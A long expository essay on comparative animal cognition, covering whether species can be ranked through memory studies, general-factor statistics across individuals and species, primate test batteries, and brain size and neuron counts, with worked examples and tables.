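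In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye tested three bonobos by recording when they pointed, rather than where they looked. The bonobos pointed out a hidden treat to a person sooner, and more often, when the person had not seen where it was. They had lived closely with people and may have learned when pointing gets them food, so the experiment is better evidence of what a bonobo can do than of what bonobos do in the wild.

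Some monkeys can also monitor their own memory. Güntürkün and Bugnyar describe tests in which rhesus monkeys could decline a question when unsure of the answer. One monkey declined a question after researchers disrupted its memory with a magnetic pulse. The monkeys may be responding to how strong a memory is, which is a useful skill even if they don't think about their own thoughts.

The best-known claim that an ape can outdo people is about Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described his performance in 2007. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, he was right on about 80 percent of trials. University students were right on about 40 percent.

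Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people could match him after practice, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who then clearly outperformed him. Ayumu's memory remains impressive, but the experiments don't show that chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than humans. His score also doesn't represent all chimpanzees, since his mother Ai did worse at the shortest exposure.

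### Improving one ability at a time

*Heliconius* butterflies have good visual memory but ordinary memory for smells, which makes them an unusually clear case of one ability improving without another. In *Modality-specific long-term memory enhancement in Heliconius butterflies*, Hodge, Alcalde Anton and colleagues (2025) tested memory for smells in 211 butterflies from two *Heliconius* species and two related species.

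The researchers first recorded whether each butterfly preferred feeders that smelled of lemongrass or of orange. For four days they put sugar solution in the feeders with the less preferred smell and bitter quinine in the others. The butterflies then spent eight days without either smell before a final test with empty feeders. All four species still chose the rewarded smell more often than chance, and the researchers found no difference between them. In an earlier experiment with yellow and purple feeders and almost the same schedule, the *Heliconius* butterflies remembered better after eight days.

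A further experiment makes it less likely that *Heliconius* butterflies simply pay more attention to colour. Hodge and colleagues trained 110 more butterflies on combinations of colour and smell, then swapped the pairings so that the good colour came with the bad smell. The species did not differ significantly in which cue they followed, although the *Heliconius* butterflies leaned slightly towards colour.

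*Heliconius* butterflies did better on one of the two tests and about the same on the one with smells. If they had simply been hungrier or calmer in captivity, they should have done better on both. These results still fit a single ranking with *Heliconius* higher, since it did not do clearly worse on either test.

Mountain chickadees, small North American birds, hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and depend on them in winter. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested 227 wild birds with sets of eight feeders. Each bird wore an electronic leg tag that opened only one feeder in a set, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders the bird tried before the right one. A bird guessing at random, without revisiting a feeder, would make 3.5 errors on average. After four days, the researchers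 switched each bird to a different feeder, making the task a reversal problem.

Birds that made fewer errors on the first task, which tested memory for places, lived longer. The researchers' model predicted an average life of 3.1 years for the best performers and 1.2 years for the worst. Scores on the reversal task did not predict lifespan, and among the 207 birds that did both tasks, the two scores were unrelated. Natural selection could therefore improve memory for places without making the birds more flexible. Welklin and colleagues did not test memory for colours, so they can't say whether the longer-lived birds had better memories in general.

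The two abilities may even conflict. A University of Colorado Boulder account of related research says that birds that did well at first tended to struggle when their feeder changed, which suggests that good long-term memory may make it harder to adjust. Welklin and colleagues, however, found no relationship between the two abilities.

Comparisons between species that store food and species that don't are less consistent. *Sex Differences in Spatial Memory in Brown-Headed Cowbirds* cites an experiment in which black-capped chickadees remembered places better than colours, while juncos, which don't store food, remembered both equally well. But *Adding the neuro to cognition* calls the behavioural evidence for better spatial memory in food storers "equivocal". Some differences between species were in which cue the birds preferred to use, and even those did not hold up in every storing and non-storing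 species. Food storers can also learn more than places. Benedict, Heinen and colleagues (2023), in *Food-caching mountain chickadees can learn abstract rules*, found that wild birds could learn a rule governing a pattern in space and time.

### Do corvids and apes share a toolkit?

In 2004 Nathan Emery and Clayton proposed that corvids and apes had separately evolved the same "tool kit" of mental abilities, an example of convergent evolution. The tool kit consisted of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and thinking ahead.

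Güntürkün and Bugnyar argue that corvids' abilities go beyond storing food and outwitting thieves, because corvids also form alliances, intervene in others' fights, console the losers and pass many tests unrelated to caching. Güntürkün and colleagues cite two reviews, one covering eight areas of cognition and the other 28, that found similar abilities in corvids, parrots and primates. These reviews are good evidence that corvids aren't narrow specialists, but they are less reliable for judging whether corvids and apes are equal, because the experiments they combine used different procedures, as the waiting times show.

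Güntürkün and colleagues argue that birds and mammals solve problems by similar mental steps. Their best evidence is that the animals make similar mistakes. Pigeons and monkeys both find it harder to tell two quantities apart when the quantities are close, and need a bigger difference when both are large. Young corvids learn about hidden objects in the same stages as children and make the same errors. Shared errors are stronger evidence than shared successes because there are many ways to get a right answer. But an error can also have a cause outside reasoning. Barton and Barrett give the example of infants who reach for the wrong hiding place until their posture changes.

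Similar errors also can't explain what makes corvids special, because pigeons share many of them. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, pigeons tested in similar ways learn more slowly than corvids and are worse at applying a rule to new examples. These differences count against Macphail's claim that all nonhuman vertebrates are equally intelligent. They also suggest that crows may outperform pigeons partly because they learn faster and apply what they learn more broadly, rather than because they have a mental ability that pigeons lack.

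Animals can behave alike for different reasons, as Güntürkün and Bugnyar concede, and the case for different mechanisms starts from this point. Cooperation, for example, may rest on self-control in one species and on sympathy in another. Finding hidden food is another example. Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* that titmice mostly recognise a site as familiar rather than recall hiding food there. In *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds*, chickadees also relied on favourite places and on whichever sites were close. So a bird can recover a lot of food without the kind of memory a person would use.

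Güntürkün and Bugnyar accept that birds and mammals may have inherited some of their shared skills from their common ancestor rather than evolving them separately. Episodic-like memory is a candidate, since rodents, pigeons and chickens have it too.

The evidence for similar performance is therefore much better than the evidence for similar mechanisms. Performance is enough to test whether species can be ranked, but not whether one shared capacity explains the ranking, because two species that solve the same problems by different means can't differ in the amount of one capacity.

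### Do the profiles cross?

Under the dominance test, two species are incomparable if each beats the other on at least one matched test that both have taken. Corvids and apes have not yet been shown to be incomparable. Apes did better than ravens on the spatial part of the shared battery, and ravens had no equally clear lead elsewhere.

Both ravens and great apes have planned ahead in exchange tasks. Güntürkün and Bugnyar note that ravens succeeded at saving a token to swap for food, after chimpanzees had failed to plan ahead in one such task. But Osvath and a colleague had already got great apes to succeed at a similar exchange in 2013. In other tests, carrion crows noticed regular shapes when baboons did not, while rhesus monkeys could judge their memory in advance when large-billed crows could not. It is hard to compare crows and monkeys from these results, because no two of the four species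 have taken both tests.

The most likely example of two species each outperforming the other at a different task comes from close relatives. Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, describes food-storing tits as specialists in remembering places, and the great tit, which doesn't store food, as unusually good at innovating and at learning by watching others. These birds have similar bodies and could easily be given the same tests. The storers' advantage in spatial memory is doubtful, however, because earlier comparisons had mixed results.

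Even a single ability, such as empathy, may need its own profile. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) divide empathy into five dimensions: registering another's feelings, registering its situation, registering its thoughts, responding flexibly, and coordinating with others. They applied the scheme to rodents, apes, canids and corvids, and found a different profile for each group. They reject an older Russian-doll model, in which each form of empathy contains the simpler ones, because some people with psychopathy understand others' thoughts well without sharing their feelings. Because the five dimensions start from a human example, the scheme may miss forms of empathy that people lack.

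Octopuses are the hardest to place. An octopus surely beats a raven at searching a crevice by touch and taste, if that counts as an ability. If ravens won even one other fair contest, neither species would rank above the other overall. Ravens very likely would win one, though keeping track of companions' ranks wouldn't be a fair choice, because octopuses are mostly solitary and have no ranks to track. For now, the two species have hardly any tests in common, so the evidence doesn't show whether either ranks above the other.

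## Do animals have a general factor of intelligence?

A species can do worse than another on one test and better on most others, so a few reversals in ranking don't rule out a general ability. A better way to look for one is to check whether high scores on many tests tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He explained this by a general factor, *g*.

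Researchers have looked for the same pattern among animals, both within a species (*g*) and across species (*G*). Only *G* bears directly on whether species form a ranking, but *g* matters to the common-cause claim because it might show that there is a general ability in which species could differ.

### How to extract a factor

Suppose 200 mice each take six tests. A researcher puts the tests on a common scale, so that each has an average of zero and a variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of one, which makes the total variance six. The researcher then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the six scores with the largest variance when the squares of the weights must add up to one. Its variance, divided by six, is the share of the total variance that it "explains". A test's loading is its correlation with the component. If all the loadings are positive,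 researchers often call the component *g*. The calculation works on any table of scores, whether the rows are people, mice or AI models.

The share has a simple formula when every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*, and *r* isn't negative. The best weights are then equal, and with *n* tests the first component explains

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

of the variance. Even if the tests are completely unrelated, the share is 1/*n*, because the component always includes some of each test's own variance.

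| Number of tests | Share if *r* = 0 | Share if *r* = 0.185 | Share if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 12 | 8% | 25% | 45% |

A correlation of 0.185 is weak, since one test then accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance in another (0.185² = 0.034). Yet six tests with this correlation between every pair produce a component that explains 32 percent of their total variance. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives 30 percent as the level above which researchers often speak of *g*. The six tests would exceed that level, but 12 tests with the same correlations would not. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance that tests share, and would attribute 18.5 percent of the total variance to the general factor however many tests there were.

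The table applies only when there are enough animals to measure the correlations accurately. With only 20 animals, six unrelated tests will typically yield a first component that explains about 30 percent of the variance, because some tests will correlate by luck. Careful researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which compares the component with those from random numbers. The signs of the loadings also help, because six unrelated tests would all load in the same direction in only about one in 32 samples.

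### Mice, monkeys, pigeons and chimpanzees

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews more than a dozen experiments, many of which used the same five tasks. The mice learned to fear a signal, avoid a punishment, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and swim to a hidden platform. In the largest experiment, with 241 mice, the first component explained 38 percent of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23 between tasks.

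Louis Matzel and colleagues checked whether this component reflected something other than learning. They gave 43 mice another 21 tests, which measured traits such as running speed, balance, exploration and reactions to stress. The component was unrelated to general activity, sensory and motor abilities, or direct measures of fear. Mice that explored more scored higher, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. In other experiments, mice with higher scores were also better at ignoring distractions and at working out an unfamiliar item's meaning by elimination. Training their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, raised their general scores.

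Not every experiment with mice found a general factor. Charles Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice, and the first component explained only 19 percent of the variance. They had included measures of activity and stress, and adding measures lowers that percentage even when the correlations stay the same. In a later study, they found a general factor only after leaving such measures out.

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The tasks' loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25, for grabbing a swinging raisin, to 0.54, for looking in a new hiding place after repeatedly finding food in an old one. All the loadings were positive, but each was the square root of a share of variance, so none could have been negative.

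Banerjee and colleagues also compared pairs of monkeys on individual tasks. Ignoring ties, the monkey with the higher general score did better 64.5 percent of the time. Random scores would give roughly 60 percent rather than 50, because each task's result also counts toward the general score. When the researchers simulated random scores, only 2.4 percent of the simulations produced a higher figure than the real one. The tamarins therefore probably had a general factor, but it was a poor guide to how a monkey would do on any one task.

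Whether pigeons showed a general factor depended on which tasks the researchers included. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 birds on learning pairs of pictures, serial reversal, remembering a picture and reacting quickly. With all four tasks, they found two components, neither with uniformly positive loadings. Without the reaction-time task, they found one component on which the other three all loaded positively. They had reason to distrust the reaction-time task because they couldn't separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to peck. But people with higher *g* tend to react slightly faster, so excluding reaction time removed a result that counted against *g*.

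Studies of chimpanzees show that the choice of statistics can matter too. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They found a general factor that passed parallel analysis, and estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it. But the tasks' loadings on the factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so some tasks were almost unrelated to it. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues had found no general factor when they reanalysed the scores of the chimpanzees that first took the battery.

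The two teams probably reached different results partly because they analyzed their data differently. Herrmann's team tested groupings of tasks chosen in advance, whereas Hopkins's team let the scores determine the components. Researchers can also "rotate" components, which redistributes the variance among several of them to make each easier to interpret. This can break up a general factor. In Hopkins's data, the unrotated version had a *g*, but the rotated version seemed to have none. Herrmann's team also found no *g* in two-year-old children, although *g* is well established in older children and adults, so the team's failure to find it in chimpanzees may be due more to the test battery than to the apes.

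### How strongly do abilities go together?

Percentages from different batteries are hard to compare, so the correlations themselves are a better guide. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The interval excludes zero, so animals that do well on one test tend to do well on another, but the tendency is weak. Poirier and colleagues regard it as relatively weak support for general intelligence. For comparison, 12 human tests whose first component explains 40 percent of the variance would have an average correlation of about 0.35.

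Tasks can yield a single factor even when many of the correlations between them are weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier studies that had each reported a single factor from six tasks. Of the 15 possible pairs of tasks, six had correlations below 0.25 in one study, eight in another and 12 in the third.

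The true correlations could be higher than the measured ones, because unreliable tests lower the measured correlation. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between animals rather than measurement error. The measured correlation between two abilities equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will be measured as 0.2.

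Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, measured reliability unusually thoroughly by giving 43 great apes five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Reliability was about 0.75 for most tasks but only 0.47 for choosing the larger of two amounts of food. As a group, the apes chose the larger amount more often than chance in every round, so the task showed that apes can do this, but it was poor at showing which apes were better at it. A measured correlation of 0.185 between two tasks would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25 if both tasks had a reliability of 0.75, and 0.39 if both had a reliability of 0.47.

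More than three-quarters of the real variation between the apes was stable over time. Some of their abilities were correlated, which Bohn and colleagues interpret as a sign of shared mental processes. But the apes belonged to four species, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between species.

Differences in motivation can make the correlations between test scores too high. An animal that is hungry, calm and attentive will do better on every test, which looks just like general intelligence. Female marmosets and tamarins, for example, have outperformed males at solving problems, but Burkart and colleagues report that the difference disappeared when researchers accounted for whether a male was paying attention. They found that experimenters had checked for such effects in rodents, but not in the primate studies of *g*.

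### Too few animals

If the true correlation between two tests is 0.185, a researcher needs about 227 animals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it (80 percent statistical power). With 22 animals, the number in each of the tamarin and pigeon studies, the power is about 13 percent. Low power also exaggerates the correlations that researchers do detect. At that sample size, a correlation must reach 0.42 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would be more than twice the true value.

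Factor analysis combines many correlations, so a study can find a general factor without detecting any one of them individually. But low statistical power is a problem throughout research on animal minds. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues examined the studies behind 28 published meta-analyses of animal learning, memory and decision-making. They took each meta-analysis's average effect as the true one and calculated each study's chance of detecting it. The average was 17 percent. It fell to 9 percent when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave out the rest. That is not far above the 5 percent chance of a significant result when no effect exists.

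After the correction, the significant results in these studies exaggerated the true effects almost eightfold on average, and about one in ten was in the wrong direction. These figures depend on how well the correction works, and they cover much more than research on *g*. Even so, they are a good reason not to put much weight on any single small study, whether or not it found a general factor.

### What does *g* measure?

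Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence from mice and primates fits general abilities better than entirely separate ones. They did not think a statistical factor was enough to establish this, so they wanted researchers to check whether *g* also predicts working memory, success on unusually hard problems, and the ability to apply a solution in a new setting. By 2017, studies had found the first two relationships in mice, but nobody had tested any of the three in primates.

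In a commentary published with the review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argued that *g* should appear in most species whether or not they have general intelligence. Random changes to something as complicated as a brain usually make it worse, so a harmful mutation that affects several abilities will tend to impair all of them. Animals with more such mutations will do worse on most tests, and the scores will correlate even if each ability has its own mechanism.

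Ruben Arslan and colleagues made a similar argument in another commentary. They pointed out that in humans *g* is also correlated with health and height. Intelligent people may look after their health better, but Arslan and colleagues suggested that some genes may also affect both intelligence and health. If harmful mutations have such wide effects, researchers should expect some correlation between abilities by default, and a small positive average like the one Poirier and colleagues later found would not be surprising. Mutations would not explain why training working memory improved other kinds of learning in the mouse experiments, but Arslan and colleagues noted that similar training studies in humans are disputed.

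A general factor can also come from tests that are less varied than they look. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, warns that several tasks may all depend on one process, such as associative learning. This is a particular concern in mouse studies, since associative learning could help in most of the five standard tasks. Associative learning is broadly useful, and Macphail thought it made up most of vertebrate intelligence. But a factor that reflected only associative learning would be narrower than general intelligence in the human sense, which includes reasoning and planning.

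Burkart and colleagues also explain how general intelligence could exist without producing *g*. Chimpanzees might all use the same general ability to learn, but one might spend its youth practising with tools and another following the politics of its group. Each would become an expert in a different area, so scores in the two areas would not correlate. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both the presence and the absence of *g* would then be consistent with it. To address this, they suggest testing animals with similar upbringings and leaving out skills that depend heavily on practice, especially tool use.

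Arslan and colleagues complained in 2017 that no well-designed study had yet produced a clear negative result in any species. Aellen and colleagues have since reported a possible example in wild-caught cleaner fish, in a paper titled *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*. Woodley (2023) called their experiment "cleverly conceived".

### Comparing primate species

The evidence for *G* looks much stronger than the evidence for *g*. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006), Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson combined published experiments on 24 primate genera, which are groups of closely related species such as the macaques. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, including detours, tool use, reversal learning and remembering where food was. Because procedures varied, the researchers ranked the genera separately within each of 30 procedures, then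 gave each genus an overall score, estimated to best fit all the rankings.

Great apes scored significantly higher overall than other primates, and no genus did unusually well on only one kind of problem. In 2007, Deaner and other colleagues found that these overall scores correlated strongly with measures of brain size.

The overall scores correctly predicted 85 percent of comparisons between two genera, which can be compared with the 64.5 percent for tamarins. Later papers often misreport this figure as the share of variance that *G* explained. As with the tamarins, some of the agreement is automatic because the same rankings were used to calculate the overall scores. Eight of the 24 genera appeared in only one procedure, so their results can't show whether they do consistently well or badly.

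The ranking rules also made the data tidier than the experimental results. If one genus clearly beat another and a third fell in between without differing significantly from either, Deaner and colleagues usually ranked all three in order. They explained that excluding such cases would have left very little to analyse. The baboons' spatial scores in the Primate Cognition Test Battery show how uncertain such a middle position can be.

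Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland looked for *G* in a different way in 2011, by counting published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. One factor explained 65 percent of the variance. By the formula, the five measures would have an average correlation of about 0.56, three times Poirier's average for individuals. Species that scored higher on this factor also tended to score higher on Deaner's *G*. Since one set of scores came from experiments and the other largely from reports of spontaneous behaviour, their agreement is good evidence that some primate species really perform better than others in many ways.

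The correlation is weaker evidence for a smooth scale across all 62 species. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three genera, *Pan* (chimpanzees and bonobos), *Pongo* (orangutans) and *Cebus* (capuchins), account for 96 percent of recorded tool use in data of this kind. When most species have hardly any recorded cases, a few exceptional species can produce much of the correlation. Tool use also depends so much on experience that Burkart and colleagues advise leaving it out of tests for *g*.

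Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, analysed similar records and found that the abilities most closely tied to *G* varied most between species and had evolved fastest. They concluded that natural selection had acted mainly on *G*. Arden and Zietsch objected that selection can act only on real traits, and a factor is a summary of scores. *G* might correspond to some real trait, such as how well neurons conduct signals, but the summary can't show that it does.

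Burkart and colleagues offer further evidence that *G* reflects a real trait. For 11 primates, Deaner's *G* accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in self-control, measured in separate experiments. If *G* were only a product of the tasks Deaner and colleagues had collected, it probably wouldn't predict results on new tasks so well.

### Seven primates, 17 tasks

A drawback of combining old experiments is that different species took different tests. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) used individual scores from 99 animals tested with comparable procedures: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks fell into four groups: resisting a tempting but wrong response, remembering where food was, keeping track of food as cups changed places, and choosing the cloth or string connected to food.

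The researchers attributed 17 percent of the variation in performance to consistent differences between species, which would correspond to *G*. Another 17 percent came from species doing better in one group of tasks than their overall level would suggest. Most of the remaining 66 percent was measurement error and other unexplained variation. A model with only a general difference between species did not fit the data.

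Great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. Spider monkeys were the best of the seven species at choosing the connected cloth or string, and orangutans were the best at resisting temptation. Different people tested the apes and the monkeys, which could have affected the comparison between them, but a single experimenter tested all three monkey species. Among the monkeys, capuchins beat macaques at resisting temptation and choosing connected objects, while macaques beat capuchins at tracking food under moving cups. Researchers have better evidence for capuchins and macaques than for crows and apes that each outperforms the other at some tasks.

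One possible reason Amici and colleagues give for finding a smaller general difference than Deaner's team is that their tasks excluded tool use, at which great apes do well, while Deaner's team had almost no tests of self-control. Their seven species were also all among the better performers in the earlier ranking. Amici and colleagues doubted that this explained their result, because testing similar species could also have made a general factor more likely to appear. Burkart and colleagues think it may matter, since specialised differences can hide a general one when species are close in overall ability. They also point out that individual scores contain more random error than species averages. Random error can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Amici and colleagues repeated the analysis using rankings of species averages, the general difference accounted for 24 percent and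 the specialised differences for 32 percent.

The two studies are compatible if general ability varies widely from lemurs to apes, but differences in specialised abilities matter more among species with similar general ability. *G* would then be useful for comparing a chimpanzee with a lemur, but much less useful for comparing a capuchin with a macaque.

### Why *g* does not imply *G*

Finding *g* among individual mice, monkeys and apes would not show that the species differ in the amount of one general ability. Suppose that in each of three invented species, individuals with better memories are also better with tools. Species A averages eight out of ten for memory and two for tools, species B averages five for both, and species C averages two for memory and eight for tools. Every species has a strong *g*, but across the species averages, better memory goes with worse tool use, so the species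 have no general ranking. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Differences within a species can also have different causes from differences between species. Harmful mutations could make some mice worse than others at everything, but Arden and Zietsch point out that they could not explain *G*. Mice and monkeys differ because they evolved separately for millions of years, not because mice have more faulty genes. That evolution could have pushed memory and tool use in the same direction or in opposite ones.

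A strong *G* across species does not imply a *g* within any of them, either. If memory, tool use and self-control were separate abilities that species always acquired in the same order, some species might have all three, others two and others just one. Comparing species would then produce a strong *G*, although individuals of one species might show no *g*. Burkart and colleagues think this unlikely, because they see no reason why separate abilities should follow the same order across species, or why the result should correlate with brain size and self-control. They may well be right about primates, but *G* could also arise if larger brains improved many separate abilities at once. Species would then have a rough ranking, but it would not reflect different amounts of a single mental capacity.

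### Why a primate scale has no place for crows

A factor summarises differences within the group that researchers tested. The invented scores below are for three monkey species and three crow species.

| Species | Memory | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Monkey 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Monkey 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Crow 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Crow 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Crow 3 | 8 | 4 |

Memory and tool use are perfectly correlated among the monkeys and also among the crows, so each group has a perfect *G*. Monkey 3 and crow 3 are the best in their groups at both abilities. But the six species together can't be ranked on a single ladder. Crow 2 has a better memory than monkey 2 but is worse with tools, and the correlation between the two abilities across all six species is slightly negative, at −0.23.

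Birds show a pattern like the one in primates. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) describes positive correlations between counts of innovation, tool use and social learning, and suggests that general processes may be more widespread than researchers had thought. But separate rankings of birds and primates don't show where a crow would rank among monkeys. That would require giving both groups the same tests and finding that the scores correlate in the same way across all the species.

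Deaner and colleagues deliberately avoided such comparisons. They studied primates partly because most primates rely on vision and have capable hands, so the same procedures should suit most of them. Even after finding *G*, they called the idea of ranking animal groups on a single scale of intelligence "flawed". An octopus can't be given a score on their *G*, because the tasks were designed for monkeys' eyes and fingers.

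## Can species be ranked by brain size or neuron count?

Researchers can weigh the brain or count the neurons of any animal, including those they can't give the tests behind *G*. A physical measure also spares them from deciding how important memory is relative to tool use.

A physical measure works as a scale of intelligence only if it predicts which animals do better on tests, among both birds and mammals.

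### Brain size

Ranking animals by brain size puts humans well below the top. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) examined an African elephant's brain that weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain. Some whales have even larger brains.

The best-known evidence for ranking species by brain size comes from Evan MacLean and colleagues. In 2014 they reported results for 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The researchers then gave it a transparent tube, and it had to go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. The other task was a version of the test in which infants keep reaching for a toy's old hiding place. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Among primates, brain size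 relative to body size also predicted success, but less well. Across all the species, it had no significant effect.

MacLean's team described the tasks as tests of self-control, but Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected to using them to draw conclusions about how self-control evolved. The tasks only require an animal to hold back a movement, whereas the cuttlefish that waited for shrimp had to give up food they could have eaten at once.

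Only seven of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table combines their results with those of MacLean's ten highest-scoring species.

| Species | Brain volume (cc) | Correct first attempts |
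|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95.0% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Dog | 87.0 | 79.1% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95.0% |
| Capuchin | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

A gorilla's brain is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's, yet jackdaws did slightly better. Even among mammals, the trend has large exceptions. Capuchins, whose brains are about a seventh the size of gorillas', matched them, and coyotes beat wolves by 18 points despite having smaller brains. Since the table leaves out the species that did worst, it can't show how strong the overall trend was. The task was also too easy to separate the best performers. Chimpanzees and ravens made no mistakes, so one might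 do better than the other on a harder task.

Experience with transparent objects complicates the comparison. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a transparent wall is, whereas Kabadayi's crows had been familiar with transparent surfaces since they were young. The crows' success still shows that a small brain is enough for the task, but some of the lower scores may reflect inexperience.

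The hiding-place task provides weaker evidence. Each animal had only one test trial, and a search under a middle cup that had never held food counted as a failure of self-control. Other researchers found that New Caledonian crows did better after they were trained to follow human hands. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a reanalysis of MacLean's data, reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance on this task, and that scores rose with brain size only among them.

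### Correcting for body size

Large bodies need more brain tissue for sensing and moving, so an elephant's extra brain tissue may not be available for solving problems. According to *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, an article on how animals judge amounts, this is the usual reason for measuring brain size relative to body size. The article also gives a reason for using absolute size. As a brain grows, its parts move further apart and may have to reorganise into more specialised units, which a relative measure can't detect.

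The best-known relative measure is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which the psychologist Harry Jerison introduced. It divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal of its size. In Jerison's version, with brain weight *E* and body weight *P* in grams,

EQ = *E* / (0.12 × *P*^(2/3)).

An EQ of 1 means that the brain is as heavy as expected. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) lists a cat with a 34.9-gram brain and a 4,500-gram body. The expected brain weight for that body is 0.12 × 4,500^(2/3), or about 32.7 grams, so the cat's EQ is 34.9/32.7, or about 1.07. If the cat grew fatter and reached 6,000 grams, its EQ would fall to about 0.88 with no change in its brain.

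Humans have an EQ of 7 or 8, far above any other species. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues explain that many researchers have considered EQ the best indicator of mental ability because it singles out humans. But if people choose a measure because it ranks humans first, that ranking isn't evidence that it measures mental ability, which was also the problem with Romanes's chart.

EQ ranks capuchins above the great apes. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues regard this as a mistake, since apes behave more flexibly, and Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that absolute brain size predicted their primate rankings better than EQ did. The case against EQ is less clear on Amici's 17 tasks, where apes did not outperform monkeys overall. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues also doubt that EQ reflects what elephants can do, citing a value of 1.3 for the African elephant, similar to a camel's or a squirrel's.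 That value is uncertain, since *Aging*, an article about elephants, gives them an EQ of about 2.0.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what brain size to expect for a given body weight. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues report that brain weight rises with body weight to the power 0.61 among carnivorans (the order that includes cats, dogs and bears) and 0.90 among primates. Doubling the body weight raises the expected brain weight by 52 percent in carnivorans and 87 percent in primates. With Jerison's exponent, the increase is 59 percent. Each choice of exponent will favour some species over others.

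For birds, correcting for body size seems to help. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that birds with larger brains for their bodies invent more new behaviour. It finds no such relationship for absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus, bustards and turkeys have large brains but poor cognitive skills. Kabadayi and colleagues, however, found that absolute brain size better predicted how ten bird species did on the cylinder task. The two results are compatible, since none of the ten was a giant bird like the ostrich.

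### Counting neurons

Two brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. Researchers now often count neurons with a method called the isotropic fractionator. They dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, floating in liquid. They then shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly and count them in small samples under a microscope. An antibody that binds to the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons.

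The table below compares four measures, including the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain. The figures for mice and humans are typical values, while the others come from one or two animals per species. The carnivorans' EQs are calculated from those animals' weights.

| Animal | Brain weight (g) | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
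| Mouse | 0.4 | 0.4 | 70 million | 14 million |
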